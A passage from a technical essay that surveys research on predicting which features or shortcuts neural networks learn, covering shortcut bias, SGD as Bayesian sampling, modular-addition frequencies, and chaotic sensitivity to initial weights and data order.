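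To make the network's input, the researchers multiply each of these two numbers by an amplification factor and by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, then add the results. Increasing the shortcut's amplification makes it a larger part of the input without changing how often its sign is right. They can also make a feature less available by passing it through several layers of a random network, which the trained network then has to undo.

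Some use of the shortcut is reasonable, because it does carry information about the class. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data. They test both on a grid of 900 combinations of the two hidden numbers, including combinations in which the signs conflict. Reliance is 1 for a classifier that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. The shortcut bias is then

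shortcut bias = reliance of the trained network − reliance of the best classifier.

If the best classifier had a reliance of −0.2 and the trained network had 0.3, for example, the shortcut bias would be 0.5.

When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it than on the core feature, even though it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in nonlinear networks than in linear ones, so a ranking of candidate features has to account for the architecture as well as the data.

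Similar effects appeared in images. When the colours of a circle and a square both helped predict the label, and the circle covered four times as many pixels, a ResNet18 was biased towards the circle even when it was less predictive. In photographs of birds, networks used the background more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey all made the networks rely more on the bird.

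Hermann and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, based on the neural tangent kernel. When a network with two layers is very wide, training it is approximately the same as kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from the labels of similar training inputs. The kernel is the formula for similarity, and it depends on the type of unit in the network. The researchers worked out how sensitive the predictions are to a change in the amplification of each feature. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. With ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

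*a* × μ,

where *a* is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class centres from zero. If two features are equally predictive, μ is the same for both, so the more available one always has the advantage. If the core feature has a predictivity of 90% and the shortcut 85%, the values of μ are 1.28 and 1.04. The shortcut then has the advantage once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the core feature.

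That figure is not a threshold for real networks, because the proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation and assumes that examples of the same class lie very close together, in which case both features would predict the label almost perfectly. The two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, so the formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The biases reported in the experiments are averages, usually over 10 runs, and could hide cases where different runs favor different features.

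### A bound from noise and signal

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training* measures simplicity by comparing noise with signal. In this account, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, treat each input as the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and random noise. A feature's noise-to-signal ratio is

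*R* = σ / ‖*v*‖,

where σ is the spread of the noise in that feature and ‖*v*‖ is the feature's magnitude. A lower ratio makes a feature easier to learn.

In the first of two phases of early training, which lasts a few steps, the network behaves almost like a linear model, and each feature's contribution to the output grows steadily. The core feature's contribution grows in proportion to its squared magnitude times the share of all examples that belong to its class. For the spurious feature, that share is replaced by the number of examples with the feature in one class minus the number in the other, divided by the total number of examples. Suppose half of 1,000 images show birds, and a sky background appears in 475 bird images and 25 others. The multiplier is 0.5 for the core feature and (475 − 25) / 1,000 = 0.45 for the sky. If the sky has twice the magnitude of the core feature, its contribution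 grows 4 × 0.45 / 0.5 = 3.6 times as fast.

The second phase is the point at which the network has learned roughly what a linear model could learn and is about to learn something more complicated. For examples that contain the usual spurious feature of their class, the theorem states that the core feature contributes at most

√2 × *R*ₛ / *R*꜀

to the output, plus error terms that shrink as the number of examples and input dimensions grows. Here *R*ₛ is the ratio for the spurious feature and *R*꜀ the ratio for the core feature. If *R*ₛ = 0.1 and *R*꜀ = 0.5, the bound is 1.414 × 0.2 ≈ 0.28. Since the correct output is 1 or −1, the core feature can supply only a small part of it, and the network must get most of the rest from the spurious feature.

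The bound is much less helpful when the two features have similar ratios. If *R*ₛ is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the bound rises to 1.13, which doesn't restrict a feature whose full contribution would be 1. The bound is below 1 only if the spurious feature's ratio is less than about 71% of the core feature's. A larger bound leaves open whether the network will use the core feature.

The proof covers a wide two-layer network trained from random weights by gradient descent on squared error. It assumes enough training examples for the number of input dimensions, orthogonal features, Gaussian noise, classes of equal size, and very few examples without the usual spurious feature. The result applies to a particular moment early in training. Yang and colleagues argue that the spurious feature keeps its influence afterwards because it already gives the right answer on most examples, which leaves little error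 to correct. This is plausible, but the theorem does not cover the rest of training.

The theory is also the basis for SPARE, a method for finding the training examples that a spurious feature affects. Early in training, the network's output for a bird against the sky moves quickly towards "bird", because the background helps. For a bird against another background, it moves more slowly or in the wrong direction. SPARE therefore trains a network for one or two passes through the data, then clusters the examples of each class by the network's output. The small clusters tend to contain the examples without the usual spurious feature, and SPARE samples these more often in further training. On coloured digits where colour matched the class in 99.5% of examples, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 0% to 83%.

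SPARE could also help find proxies missing from the list of candidates. On a set of photographs with no known spurious features, researchers who looked at the clusters after a few epochs found that a network was using green leaves to recognise insects and was mistaking many frogs for insects. The network still relied on leaves at the end of training. But SPARE identifies affected examples within a run, and was not designed to predict which of several runs will rely on leaves.

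### A linear shortcut against an XOR signal

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a setting with a core feature that always predicts the label and a shortcut that sometimes fails to. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all 1 or −1. The first two numbers form the core feature, and the label is 1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

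Their proof follows an ordinary two-layer ReLU network through training, without treating it as a linear model. The shortcut starts with a large advantage because it correlates with the label on its own. Neither of the first two numbers does, so the network has to learn them jointly, and the initial gradient towards doing so is smaller by a factor of roughly √*d* (10 for an input of 100 numbers). Both features then grow exponentially, but the shortcut stays ahead. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, those examples have little further effect on its weights. They had provided most of the gradient towards XOR, so the core feature almost stops growing.

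The network must adopt the shortcut if λ is much smaller than 1/log *d*, given suitable conditions on its width, learning rate, batch size and initial weights. As *d* grows, accuracy then tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on those where it is wrong. This holds with high probability over the initial weights and the training examples, so almost every seed gives the same result. By this stage of training, the same network would have learned XOR if there had been no shortcut. The condition applies as *d* grows, so it doesn't give an exact cut-off for a network of a particular size.

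If the shortcut fails more often, the examples where it is wrong eventually matter. They reduce the network's reliance on the shortcut and push it towards XOR. In simulations with *d* = 100 and a large enough λ, some neurons began to learn XOR at around step 500. Others kept the shortcut, and the network split into separate parts for the two features. In a simplified model of one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the XOR signal grows at a rate of

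2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ).

This is about 0.40 when the shortcut fails in 10% of examples and 0.09 when it fails in 1%, so reducing the failures tenfold makes XOR grow about four times more slowly. In such cases a forecast has to specify how long training will last, because a network that follows the shortcut at one point may learn the core feature later.

### Training as sampling from simple functions

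The sampling result that Hubinger cited for the simplicity view comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020). They compare two probabilities for each function (a complete set of answers). One is how often training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds the function. The other, which they call the Bayesian posterior probability, is how often random weights that fit the training data produce it.

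The connection with simplicity comes from the way weights correspond to functions. Far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones. Scimeca and colleagues cite a bound on the probability that random weights produce a function *f*,

*p*(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *K*(*f*) is an estimate of the function's complexity and *a* and *b* are constants. The bound falls exponentially as complexity rises, and they use it to explain why their networks preferred colour. However, it is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be improbable.

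Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each setting. In the main experiment, the networks learned from 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The researchers identified each network's function by its answers to 100 test images. There are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, yet a few dozen of them accounted for 90% of the trained networks. The same functions dominated the random sampling, and a given function's probability under training was usually within a factor of 10 of its probability under random sampling. The agreement held across several optimisers, architectures and datasets.

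If this also held for proxies, a forecaster could estimate the base rate of colour without any training runs, by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the functions that follow colour. The experiments don't establish this, because they compared functions on ordinary test images, where networks that follow different proxies can give identical answers. Repeating the comparison on the images of a conflict test would address this problem. A forecaster would also need to distinguish a base rate of 5% from one of 50%, and accuracy to within a factor of 10 is too coarse for that, though it is impressive when probabilities range over dozens of orders of magnitude.

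The sampling is also open to doubt. Almost no random network fits 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. They note that Wenzel and colleagues, who studied networks of finite width, found larger differences between sampling and training. Mingard and colleagues also report smaller effects of the optimiser, batch size and learning rate, which could determine which of two similarly probable proxies a network adopts.

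Theory gives further reasons for caution. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from the posterior if its gradient noise were constant throughout training, equally strong in every direction and of the right overall size. Real gradient noise need not meet these conditions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes SGD with a constant step size as moving to one optimum and then bouncing around near it, so a single run samples only a small region of the possible weights. This is compatible with Mingard and colleagues' result about the distribution over many separate runs, but it means that one long run can't stand in for that distribution.

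### When the candidates nearly tie

Like any forecast from the recipe alone, these rankings are the same for every seed. The posterior is too, because it averages over all possible initial weights.

This matters little when the candidates are far apart. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters and orientation more than 273,000, so a forecaster could predict colour for every run and rarely be wrong. With size and shape, even the ranking depends on the measure. In the maze study, the red and green channels showed a yellow line equally well, and about as many agents preferred one as the other. A forecast of 50% for each channel would have been close to the base rate among agents with a clear preference, but it would not have helped predict which channel any one of them would prefer.

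## Forecasting from the initial weights and the first gradients

The initial weights could be used to distinguish two runs of the same recipe before training starts. The model below shows how they can still matter at the end of training. This isn't obvious, because they are small random numbers that training changes thousands of times. The model is an invented illustration, not a published result.

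### Two features that share one error

A network has to output a number *z*, and it receives two features, *a*₁*z* and *a*₂*z*. Each determines *z* exactly, so they are equally predictive. The constants *a*₁ and *a*₂ represent availability, because a feature with a larger constant needs a smaller weight. The network multiplies each feature by an effective weight *w*ᵢ and adds the results. As a fraction of *z*, its error is

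*e* = 1 − *a*₁*w*₁ − *a*₂*w*₂.

Suppose that each feature passes through two layers, and that its weights in both layers equal *u*ᵢ, so that *w*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ². Training minimises half the average squared error, and *z*² averages 1. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each layer weight then changes at the rate *a*ᵢ*eu*ᵢ, so the two stay equal. The effective weight changes at the rate

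d*w*ᵢ/d*t* = 2*u*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ*eu*ᵢ = 2*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ*e*.

A weight therefore grows in proportion to its current size. Dividing both sides by *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ leaves 2*e* on the right, which is the same for both features because they share one error. It follows that

ln(*w*₁/*w*₁(0)) / *a*₁ = ln(*w*₂/*w*₂(0)) / *a*₂

at every moment of training, where *w*ᵢ(0) is the starting weight. Training ends when *e* reaches 0, which gives a second equation, and together the two equations determine both final weights. The only things that enter them are the availabilities and the starting weights, so the start fixes the final split.

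The table gives the results for *a*₁ = 1 and *a*₂ = 0.8. A feature's share is its part of the final output, *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ.

| Start of *w*₁ | Start of *w*₂ | Share of feature 1 | Share of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 28% | 72% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 64% | 36% |

When both weights start equal, the more available feature supplies most of the output. A tenfold head start for the less available feature reverses this, but not when both weights start a thousand times smaller, because they then have further to grow and the more available feature has longer to catch up. While its weight grows by a factor *G*, it gains on the other by a factor *G*^0.2, which is about 4 for thousandfold growth and about 16 for millionfold growth. Only the second is enough to overcome a tenfold head start. For an even split, the less available feature needs a head start of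 4.3 times if the other feature's weight, *w*₁, starts at 0.001, and of 17 times if it starts at 0.000001.

If the features are equally available, the ratio of their weights never changes in this model, so the initial weights alone determine each feature's share. If one weight starts ten times as large as the other, the shares are 91% and 9% at any initial scale.

That depends on each weight growing at a rate proportional to its size. If each feature had a single weight instead of a product of two, training would only add to the initial weight. Starting *w*₂ at 0.01 instead of 0.001 would then change the shares by about half a percentage point.

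### Reading the first gradient

The first few steps of training can mislead a forecaster, who might prefer to watch them in a large network because nobody can identify a single weight for a feature such as colour. In the second and third rows of the model's table, *w*₂ initially grows eight times as fast as *w*₁, because it starts ten times as large and feature 2 is 0.8 times as available. Yet feature 2 wins in one row and feature 1 in the other. The gradient is much more useful when the forecaster divides it by the weight, which gives 2*a*₁*e* and 2*a*₂*e*. The ratio of these is the relative availability, and the forecaster can calculate the final split from it and the initial weights.

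Much of the first gradient is also the same for every seed, because it comes from the data. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), networks readily learn the features with the greatest variance in the raw data early in training. In the paper's dataset of coloured digits, where colour matched the label 90% of the time, the difference between the two colours accounted for about 25% of the variance of the images.

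The common part can even erase the effect of the initial draw. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, some neurons start with a shortcut weight whose sign conflicts with that of their output weight. A very short first phase of training aligns the signs before the shortcut's main growth begins. This helps explain how their theorem can hold for almost every seed.

Data order has no effect in the two-feature model, because every example changes both features in the same proportion. In real data, colour may be vivid in one image and faint in the next, so a few early batches could favour either feature. A forecast based only on the initial weights does not account for the order of the batches.

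### Twenty-nine ways to add

Researchers have tested the idea on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 59, for example, 40 + 30 = 11. A network can solve this by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. At Fourier frequency *k*, the number *t* sits *kt*/59 of a full turn around the circle, so counting from 0 to 59 goes round *k* times. Frequencies *k* and 59 − *k* give the same circle in opposite directions, which leaves 29 different frequencies.

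Trained networks use a few of these at once. As *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) explains, drawing on earlier work, the score for each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* is a sum of terms

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59),

one for each frequency in use. Every term reaches its maximum at the correct answer. A wrong answer can come close on one frequency, but it is harder to come close on several. The paper also checked, with a modulus of 31, that networks depend on their leading frequencies. Removing these reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones, in every seed.

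Over many seeds, each of the 29 frequencies must survive equally often. If we relabel every number *t* as 2*t*, all the sums remain correct and frequency 2 becomes frequency 1. Because 59 is prime, a similar relabelling can turn any frequency into any other, and random initial weights are just as likely under one labelling as under another. If four frequencies survive in each run, the base rate for each is 4/29, or about 14%. Knowing the recipe can't improve on that forecast, so a better one has to use information from the individual run.

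Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, looked for such a forecast in the network's embedding, a table that gives each of the 59 numbers 128 trainable values, which start out random. A Fourier transform splits the table into 29 circular components, one for each frequency, and the squared size of a component is that frequency's signal. All 29 signals are roughly similar at the start, but after 30,000 steps all but three to five are close to zero.

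The researchers trained the network 50 times from one initial embedding, varying the other initial weights and the training examples, to separate the embedding's influence from other randomness. They did this for 10 embeddings and recorded how often each frequency survived. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85.

That is a strong result, but the survival rate is an average over 50 runs, so a forecaster could predict it exactly and still be unsure about the next run. The correlation with a single run's outcome would be lower. Ding and colleagues say that large initial signals make survival more likely but don't guarantee it.

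They also tested whether the initial embedding matters by changing it directly. They enlarged or shrank one frequency, left the others alone, and trained from the result. The altered frequency survived almost every time when it was far stronger than the rest, but rarely when it was far weaker. This experiment makes it much less likely that the correlation came from something else that varied with the signal.

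In another test, the researchers set two frequencies well above the others, which started near zero. The stronger of the two always survived, and the other survived more often the closer it was to the first. But training sometimes revived a frequency that had started near zero and lost the weaker of the two. Even when the researchers removed every frequency except one from the initial embedding, the network ended up with four. This can't happen in the two-feature model, where a weight that starts at exactly zero stays there. In the real network, the later layers also contain random weights, and gradients passing back through them can restore a missing frequency. A forecast based only on the initial embedding will therefore miss some of the surviving frequencies.

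### Does the early classifier beat the base rate?

Ding and colleagues then added a measure of the first gradients, the change in each frequency's signal over a step. This change includes the effect of weight decay as well as the gradient of the training error. Weight decay made all the signals shrink, but the frequencies whose signals shrank least were more likely to survive. Plotting each frequency by its initial signal and its rate of change at step 4 partly separated the survivors from the rest. A linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with a straight line, classified 83.8% of frequencies correctly.

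This sounds impressive for four steps out of 30,000. But most frequencies die, so a rule that always predicts death does well too:

| Survivors out of 29 | Accuracy of always answering "dead" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 89.7% |
| 4 | 86.2% |
| 5 | 82.8% |

The researchers don't state the proportions of survivors and dead frequencies in the classifier's data, so we can't tell from its 83.8% accuracy how much the early reading added. If the proportions were natural, the rule would do about as well as the classifier, and probably better. If the researchers balanced the two groups first, the rule would score 50%, and the classifier would be a large improvement.

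A more informative test would ask the forecaster to name four survivors in each run. If four do survive, random guessing would average about 0.55 correct guesses out of four (4 × 4/29), and an average well above that would be a real gain. A Brier score would also work, and its baseline would be 0.119, the score for giving every frequency the base rate of 14%. Either test could use the same data.

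The recipe affects how many frequencies survive. Ding and colleagues found that the number rises with embedding size and falls as weight decay increases. Without weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalise. One of the two learning rules in *Grokking Can Be Steered* also produced networks that spread their dependence over more frequencies. In this task, therefore, the recipe predicts how many frequencies will survive, and the initial weights give some indication of which ones.

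Ding and colleagues also fitted linear differential equations to the 29 signals, and these reproduced the course of training well. Some frequencies seemed to help each other grow and others to hold each other back. However, they estimated the coefficients from the first 1,000 steps of the same training, and forecasting a new run would require knowing the coefficients before those steps.

### A race inside each neuron

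*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of the same task that explains why a small initial lead can decide the outcome. The network studied has one hidden layer. Each neuron has one input weight and one output weight for every number, so each set of weights can be written as a sum of waves, one for each frequency. A neuron starts with all the frequencies and has only one by the end of training.

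For a given neuron and frequency, let α be the size of the input wave, β the size of the output wave, and φ and ψ their phases, which say where each wave has its peak. The misalignment is *D* = 2φ − ψ. While all the weights are still small, training with modulus *p* approximately follows

dα/d*t* = 2*p*αβ cos *D*

dβ/d*t* = *p*α² cos *D*

d*D*/d*t* = −*p*(4β − α²/β) sin *D*.

When the phases are aligned, cos *D* is 1 and both waves grow as fast as their sizes allow. When the phases are more than a quarter of a turn apart, cos *D* is negative and the waves shrink at first. Under the third equation, *D* moves towards zero, and it moves faster when the waves are larger. A frequency therefore grows faster if it starts large and well aligned, and each of these increases the effect of the other.

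Each of the three equations involves only one frequency, so the frequencies grow separately. They compete only in that the first to become large dominates the neuron.

Leads also widen in this race, whereas in the two-feature model with equal availability they stayed the same. The growing waves approach the ratio α² = 2β². If we assume that ratio and perfect alignment from the start, the second equation becomes dβ/d*t* = 2*p*β², whose solution is

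β(*t*) = β(0) / (1 − 2*p*β(0)*t*).

Suppose one frequency starts 10% larger than another. When the larger one has grown tenfold, it is twice as large as the other, and when it has grown a hundredfold, it is 11 times as large. This differs from the two-feature model because the neurons in this theory square their input. The output therefore depends on three weights multiplied together instead of two, so a weight's percentage growth rate rises as it grows.

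He and colleagues prove that if all the frequencies in a neuron start with the same magnitude, the one with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate, with a probability that approaches 1 as *p* increases. The equations and simulations also give evidence that a larger initial magnitude helps. The theorem doesn't cover the case where one frequency starts larger and another starts better aligned, but a forecaster could still find the winner by solving the three equations for each frequency, which takes far less computation than training the network. Forecasting from initial weights requires a shortcut like this, and none is known for most tasks.

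*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to other operations that combine two elements of a finite set. Its result for commutative operations, where order doesn't matter, contains both kinds of forecast. Over random starts, each neuron is equally likely to end with any of the available components (the counterparts of frequencies). But for a particular start, the initially dominant component almost surely remains dominant, and the others shrink exponentially relative to it.

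These proofs assume very small initial weights, gradient flow and training on every possible pair of inputs. They also concern single neurons rather than whole networks. When He and colleagues trained 512 neurons with modulus 23, the neurons together used all 11 frequencies. At that width, predicting each neuron's frequency doesn't help predict which frequencies the network will use, because it always uses all of them. The smaller network that Ding and colleagues trained kept only a few frequencies, perhaps because all its neurons share one embedding and weight decay was strong.

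The same would apply to proxies if neurons adopted them independently. With 512 neurons that each had an even chance of following colour or shape, the share following colour would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only about 2 percentage points, so every run would end up mixed. But many of the maze agents had strong preferences, so either a few neurons mattered far more than the rest, or what one neuron learned affected the others.

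### Precursors before training

Another toy task, from research on the lottery ticket hypothesis, shows such interactions. The hypothesis is that a large network contains a sparse subnetwork that can match the full network when reset to its initial weights and trained alone. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) asked what such a subnetwork preserves.

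Their networks learn to answer "yes" if any one of several clauses is true. A clause is true when four particular inputs are all on. For a neuron that contributes to "yes", the typical learned pattern for a clause is four positive weights. For a neuron that contributes to "no", it is one positive and three negative. Since the researchers know these patterns in advance, they can look at every combination of neuron and clause before training and count how many of the four signs are wrong. (A mixing layer scrambles the inputs first, so they do the counting after translating the weights back into the original inputs.)

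In an ordinary network with 32 hidden neurons, 39% of all locations started with at most one wrong sign, compared with 59% of the locations that ended up with a finished pattern. A location that starts this close is therefore a little over twice as likely to end with a pattern as one that doesn't, so the initial weights help predict the outcome but leave much of it uncertain. The difference was larger in the sparse subnetworks, where the figures were 37% and 69%. But Bebchuk and Shavit chose those subnetworks by training the full network first, so the larger difference partly reflects knowledge of how training turned out.

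Some locations started close and still lost their pattern. This happened more often on crowded neurons, where several clauses had promising starts. A forecaster who scored each candidate separately would be too optimistic about the candidates on these neurons. Forecasts of which patterns would appear somewhere in the network held up better than forecasts of where, because the pattern for a clause often reappeared on a different neuron when the researchers retrained a subnetwork.

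Bebchuk and Shavit also compared ways of identifying the important parts of the network before training or within its first 20 epochs. Methods that measured how close each location was to a pattern, and whether it was moving closer, recovered more of the final patterns than standard methods that score individual weights or gradients. These methods were only slightly more accurate than keeping the largest weights. This suggests that forecasts should, where possible, measure the network at the start of training in terms of the candidate features, although here the researchers knew the features exactly. They caution that their account applies to small networks learning Boolean formulas and has not yet been shown to extend to larger models.

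### From a representation to a proxy

A network that has fully learned addition modulo 59 gives the right answer for all 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, whichever of these frequencies it uses, so no conflict test on those inputs could distinguish two such networks. A harmful proxy matters only because it leads to different behaviour, so predicting which representation a network will form is not yet predicting a harmful proxy.

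In the XOR model, the shortcut does lead to different behaviour, but the data determine the outcome and the seed hardly matters. Safety forecasts concern a case between these two, in which the candidate proxies are almost equally available but lead to different behaviour outside training. The red and green channels in the maze study are a good example, and an idealised version of them shows what the initial weights can determine.

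Suppose every training image contains only black, white and yellow. The red and green channels are identical in every pixel, so the first-layer weights that read red and those that read green receive exactly the same updates throughout training. The difference between them at the end is the difference they started with, or less if weight decay has shrunk it. If the agent later prefers a red line to a green one, that preference must depend on its initial weights.

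It may not be possible to read an agent's colour preference from its initial weights. A first-layer filter that starts out more sensitive to red affects behaviour only if later layers come to rely on it, and training determines whether they do. If training changes the filters by much more than their initial differences, the agent will respond almost equally to both colours, and there will be little preference to predict.

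The argument provides a test like the one Ding and colleagues ran on frequencies, but with behaviour as the outcome. The experimenter swaps the red and green weights in the first layer before training and keeps every other random choice the same. On the idealised images, the run repeats exactly, except that the two sets of weights have changed places, so an agent that would have gone to the red line goes to the green one.

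## Finding the point in training at which the outcome is settled

The run with swapped weights might not mirror the original run exactly, because computers round as they add. Summing the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and swapping the red and green weights changes the order. The two agents will still behave as mirror images if training keeps that difference tiny, but they may adopt unrelated preferences if training makes it grow.

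### Why a deterministic process can be hard to predict

Here, a process is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state can grow into large ones. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) gives the example of a ball on the peak of a gable roof. A very small change in the ball's position determines which side it rolls down, even if nothing random happens to it.

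Measuring the starting state much more precisely extends a prediction only modestly. Suppose the difference between two runs doubles every 10 steps. A difference of one ten-millionth reaches 1 after about 23 doublings, or 230 steps. Knowing the starting state a thousand times more precisely would add only about 10 doublings, or 100 steps.

A chaotic training run can still be repeated. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) describes software that reproduces training bit for bit in the same computing environment, although different hardware would give slightly different numbers. But a replay takes as much computation as the original run, and a forecast has to use less, for example by simplifying the network or ignoring the later batches. Each simplification introduces an error, and in a chaotic process these errors grow.

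### Forking a run and measuring the barrier

Researchers can find out when a training run stops being so sensitive to randomness by forking it. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced this method in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained an image classifier for *k* steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and different random changes to the images. They repeated this for many values of *k*.

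To compare the finished copies, they mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the error of each mixture. This amounts to walking in a straight line from one network to the other. The error barrier is

highest error along the line − average error of the two ends.

For example, two copies of ResNet-20 might each misclassify 8% of images from CIFAR-10. If the worst mixture does no better than guessing among the ten classes, its error is 90% and the barrier is 82 percentage points. A barrier near zero means the copies lie in the same basin, a connected region of weights with low error. Frankle and colleagues treated a barrier below 2 points as no barrier.

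When they forked at the very start, every network except the smallest ended with a large barrier. Later forks ended in the same basin:

| Network | Task | No barrier if forked from |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | handwritten digits | the start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.5% of training) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) |

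The ImageNet figures come from test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any point the researchers tried.

Copies that split late also have less time to move apart, which could produce the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues tested this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by giving every copy a full-length training run after the split. The barriers hardly changed, so the state of the network at the split mattered, not just the training time remaining.

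### How quickly sensitivity falls

Forking a run with new data orders disturbs the two copies at every step, so it can't show how small a disturbance would have been enough to change the outcome. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) trained a network to a chosen point, copied it, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. They removed all other randomness, so any difference at the end must come from that one change.

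They made the change at the start or after 0.5%, 2%, 10% or 50% of training, and measured its size relative to the network's random initial weights. Some changes imitated one extra training step on a random batch, and others were random noise in all directions. The researchers compared the finished networks in four ways:

- the straight-line distance between their weights;
- the loss barrier, which is the same idea as the error barrier but uses the training loss;
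- the loss barrier after reordering the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as possible;
- the difference between their internal activity on the same inputs, expressed as an angle from 0 (the same) to 90 degrees (unrelated).

In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, changing the weights by 0.01% at the start of training reliably led to a large barrier, and changing a single weight was enough. The same changes had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Halfway through, it took a change of about 10% of the initial scale to produce a barrier. At the start, it made little difference whether the change imitated a training step or went in a random direction, so the sensitivity came mainly from the state of the network.

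Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function if one is a copy of the other with its neurons reordered, but reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers. A better method of matching neurons might find a reordering that does, though Altıntaş and colleagues consider this unlikely. The networks' internal activity also differed more when the change was earlier or larger.

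Wider and shallower networks, larger batches and a slower initial rise in the learning rate all made training less sensitive, but a change at the start still produced barriers even when the wider, shallower design was combined with the slower rise. Both the distance and the barrier grew more slowly than the exponential rate in textbook chaos, so the doubling example above overstates how fast these networks separate.

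In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for when the chaotic phase ends. They changed the weights by about 10⁻⁷, close to the rounding error on a number near 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and compared the changed and unchanged networks at many later points. In VGG-16, a substantial barrier appeared only if the change came before about step 2,500 and the comparison came after it. The disagreement rate, the share of test images that the two networks label differently, followed a similar pattern. In ResNet-20, the turning point came between steps 100 and 500.

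Learning continues after the turning point. Zhou and colleagues tracked how much a training step on one image would change the network's output on another. The pattern of these effects kept changing, but within a much narrower range than before the turning point.

Frankle and colleagues found that VGG-16 became stable before ResNet-20, while Zhou and colleagues found the reverse. The two groups used different disturbances and criteria, so a figure such as "3% of training" applies only to the training recipe and test that produced it.

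### Fine-tuning

Starting from pretrained rather than random weights usually makes a model much less sensitive. Altıntaş and colleagues found this when they trained a ResNet-50 on one image dataset and fine-tuned it on another. Fine-tuning was more stable from a late pretraining checkpoint than from an early one, and moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was more stable than the reverse.

Language models did not follow the same rule. The researchers took copies of BERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps and fine-tuned each on several tasks. On two of the tasks, both involving inference between sentences, the fully pretrained model had the largest barriers. More pretraining also sometimes made OLMo less stable when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They suggest that a model may fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this.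 Within fine-tuning, earlier changes still led to larger barriers.

Starting every run from the same pretrained model therefore doesn't guarantee the same outcome. The distance between two fine-tuned language models' weights also doesn't show how far the models have separated. Larger distances went with larger barriers in the image networks trained from scratch, but the language models showed little or no such relationship.

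### When only the data order changes

Data order differs from rounding error in that a forecaster could know it in advance. It affects the result because each update moves the weights, and the network computes its next gradient at the new position. Let *g*ᴬ and *g*ᴮ be the gradients for two batches at the same starting weights, and let *H*ᴬ and *H*ᴮ be the matrices that give the change in each gradient as the weights move. With learning rate η, the weights after training on A and then B differ from the weights after B and then A by approximately

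η²(*H*ᴮ*g*ᴬ − *H*ᴬ*g*ᴮ).

This is usually a small difference, but in the chaotic phase a small difference can be enough.

LeDoux tested how much order alone can do, using addition modulo 9,973. The training set contained 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. Four networks started from the same weights and saw the same pairs equally often:

| Order of the examples | Accuracy on new pairs |
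|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder on division by 99, the same every epoch | 99.5% after 487 epochs |
| One random order, the same every epoch | 99.5% after 659 epochs |
| A new random order every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the correct answer, the same every epoch | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs |

The order also affected which Fourier frequency the network used. With the remainder-based order, frequency 101 was the strongest by the third epoch. LeDoux attributes this to the spacing of the examples, since 9,973 / 99 ≈ 101. The same frequency was strongest in all six seeds, though each had different initial weights and a different sample of pairs. With the fixed random order, frequency 2,205 became the strongest instead. In modular addition with ordinary shuffling, by contrast, the initial weights give some indication of which frequencies will survive.

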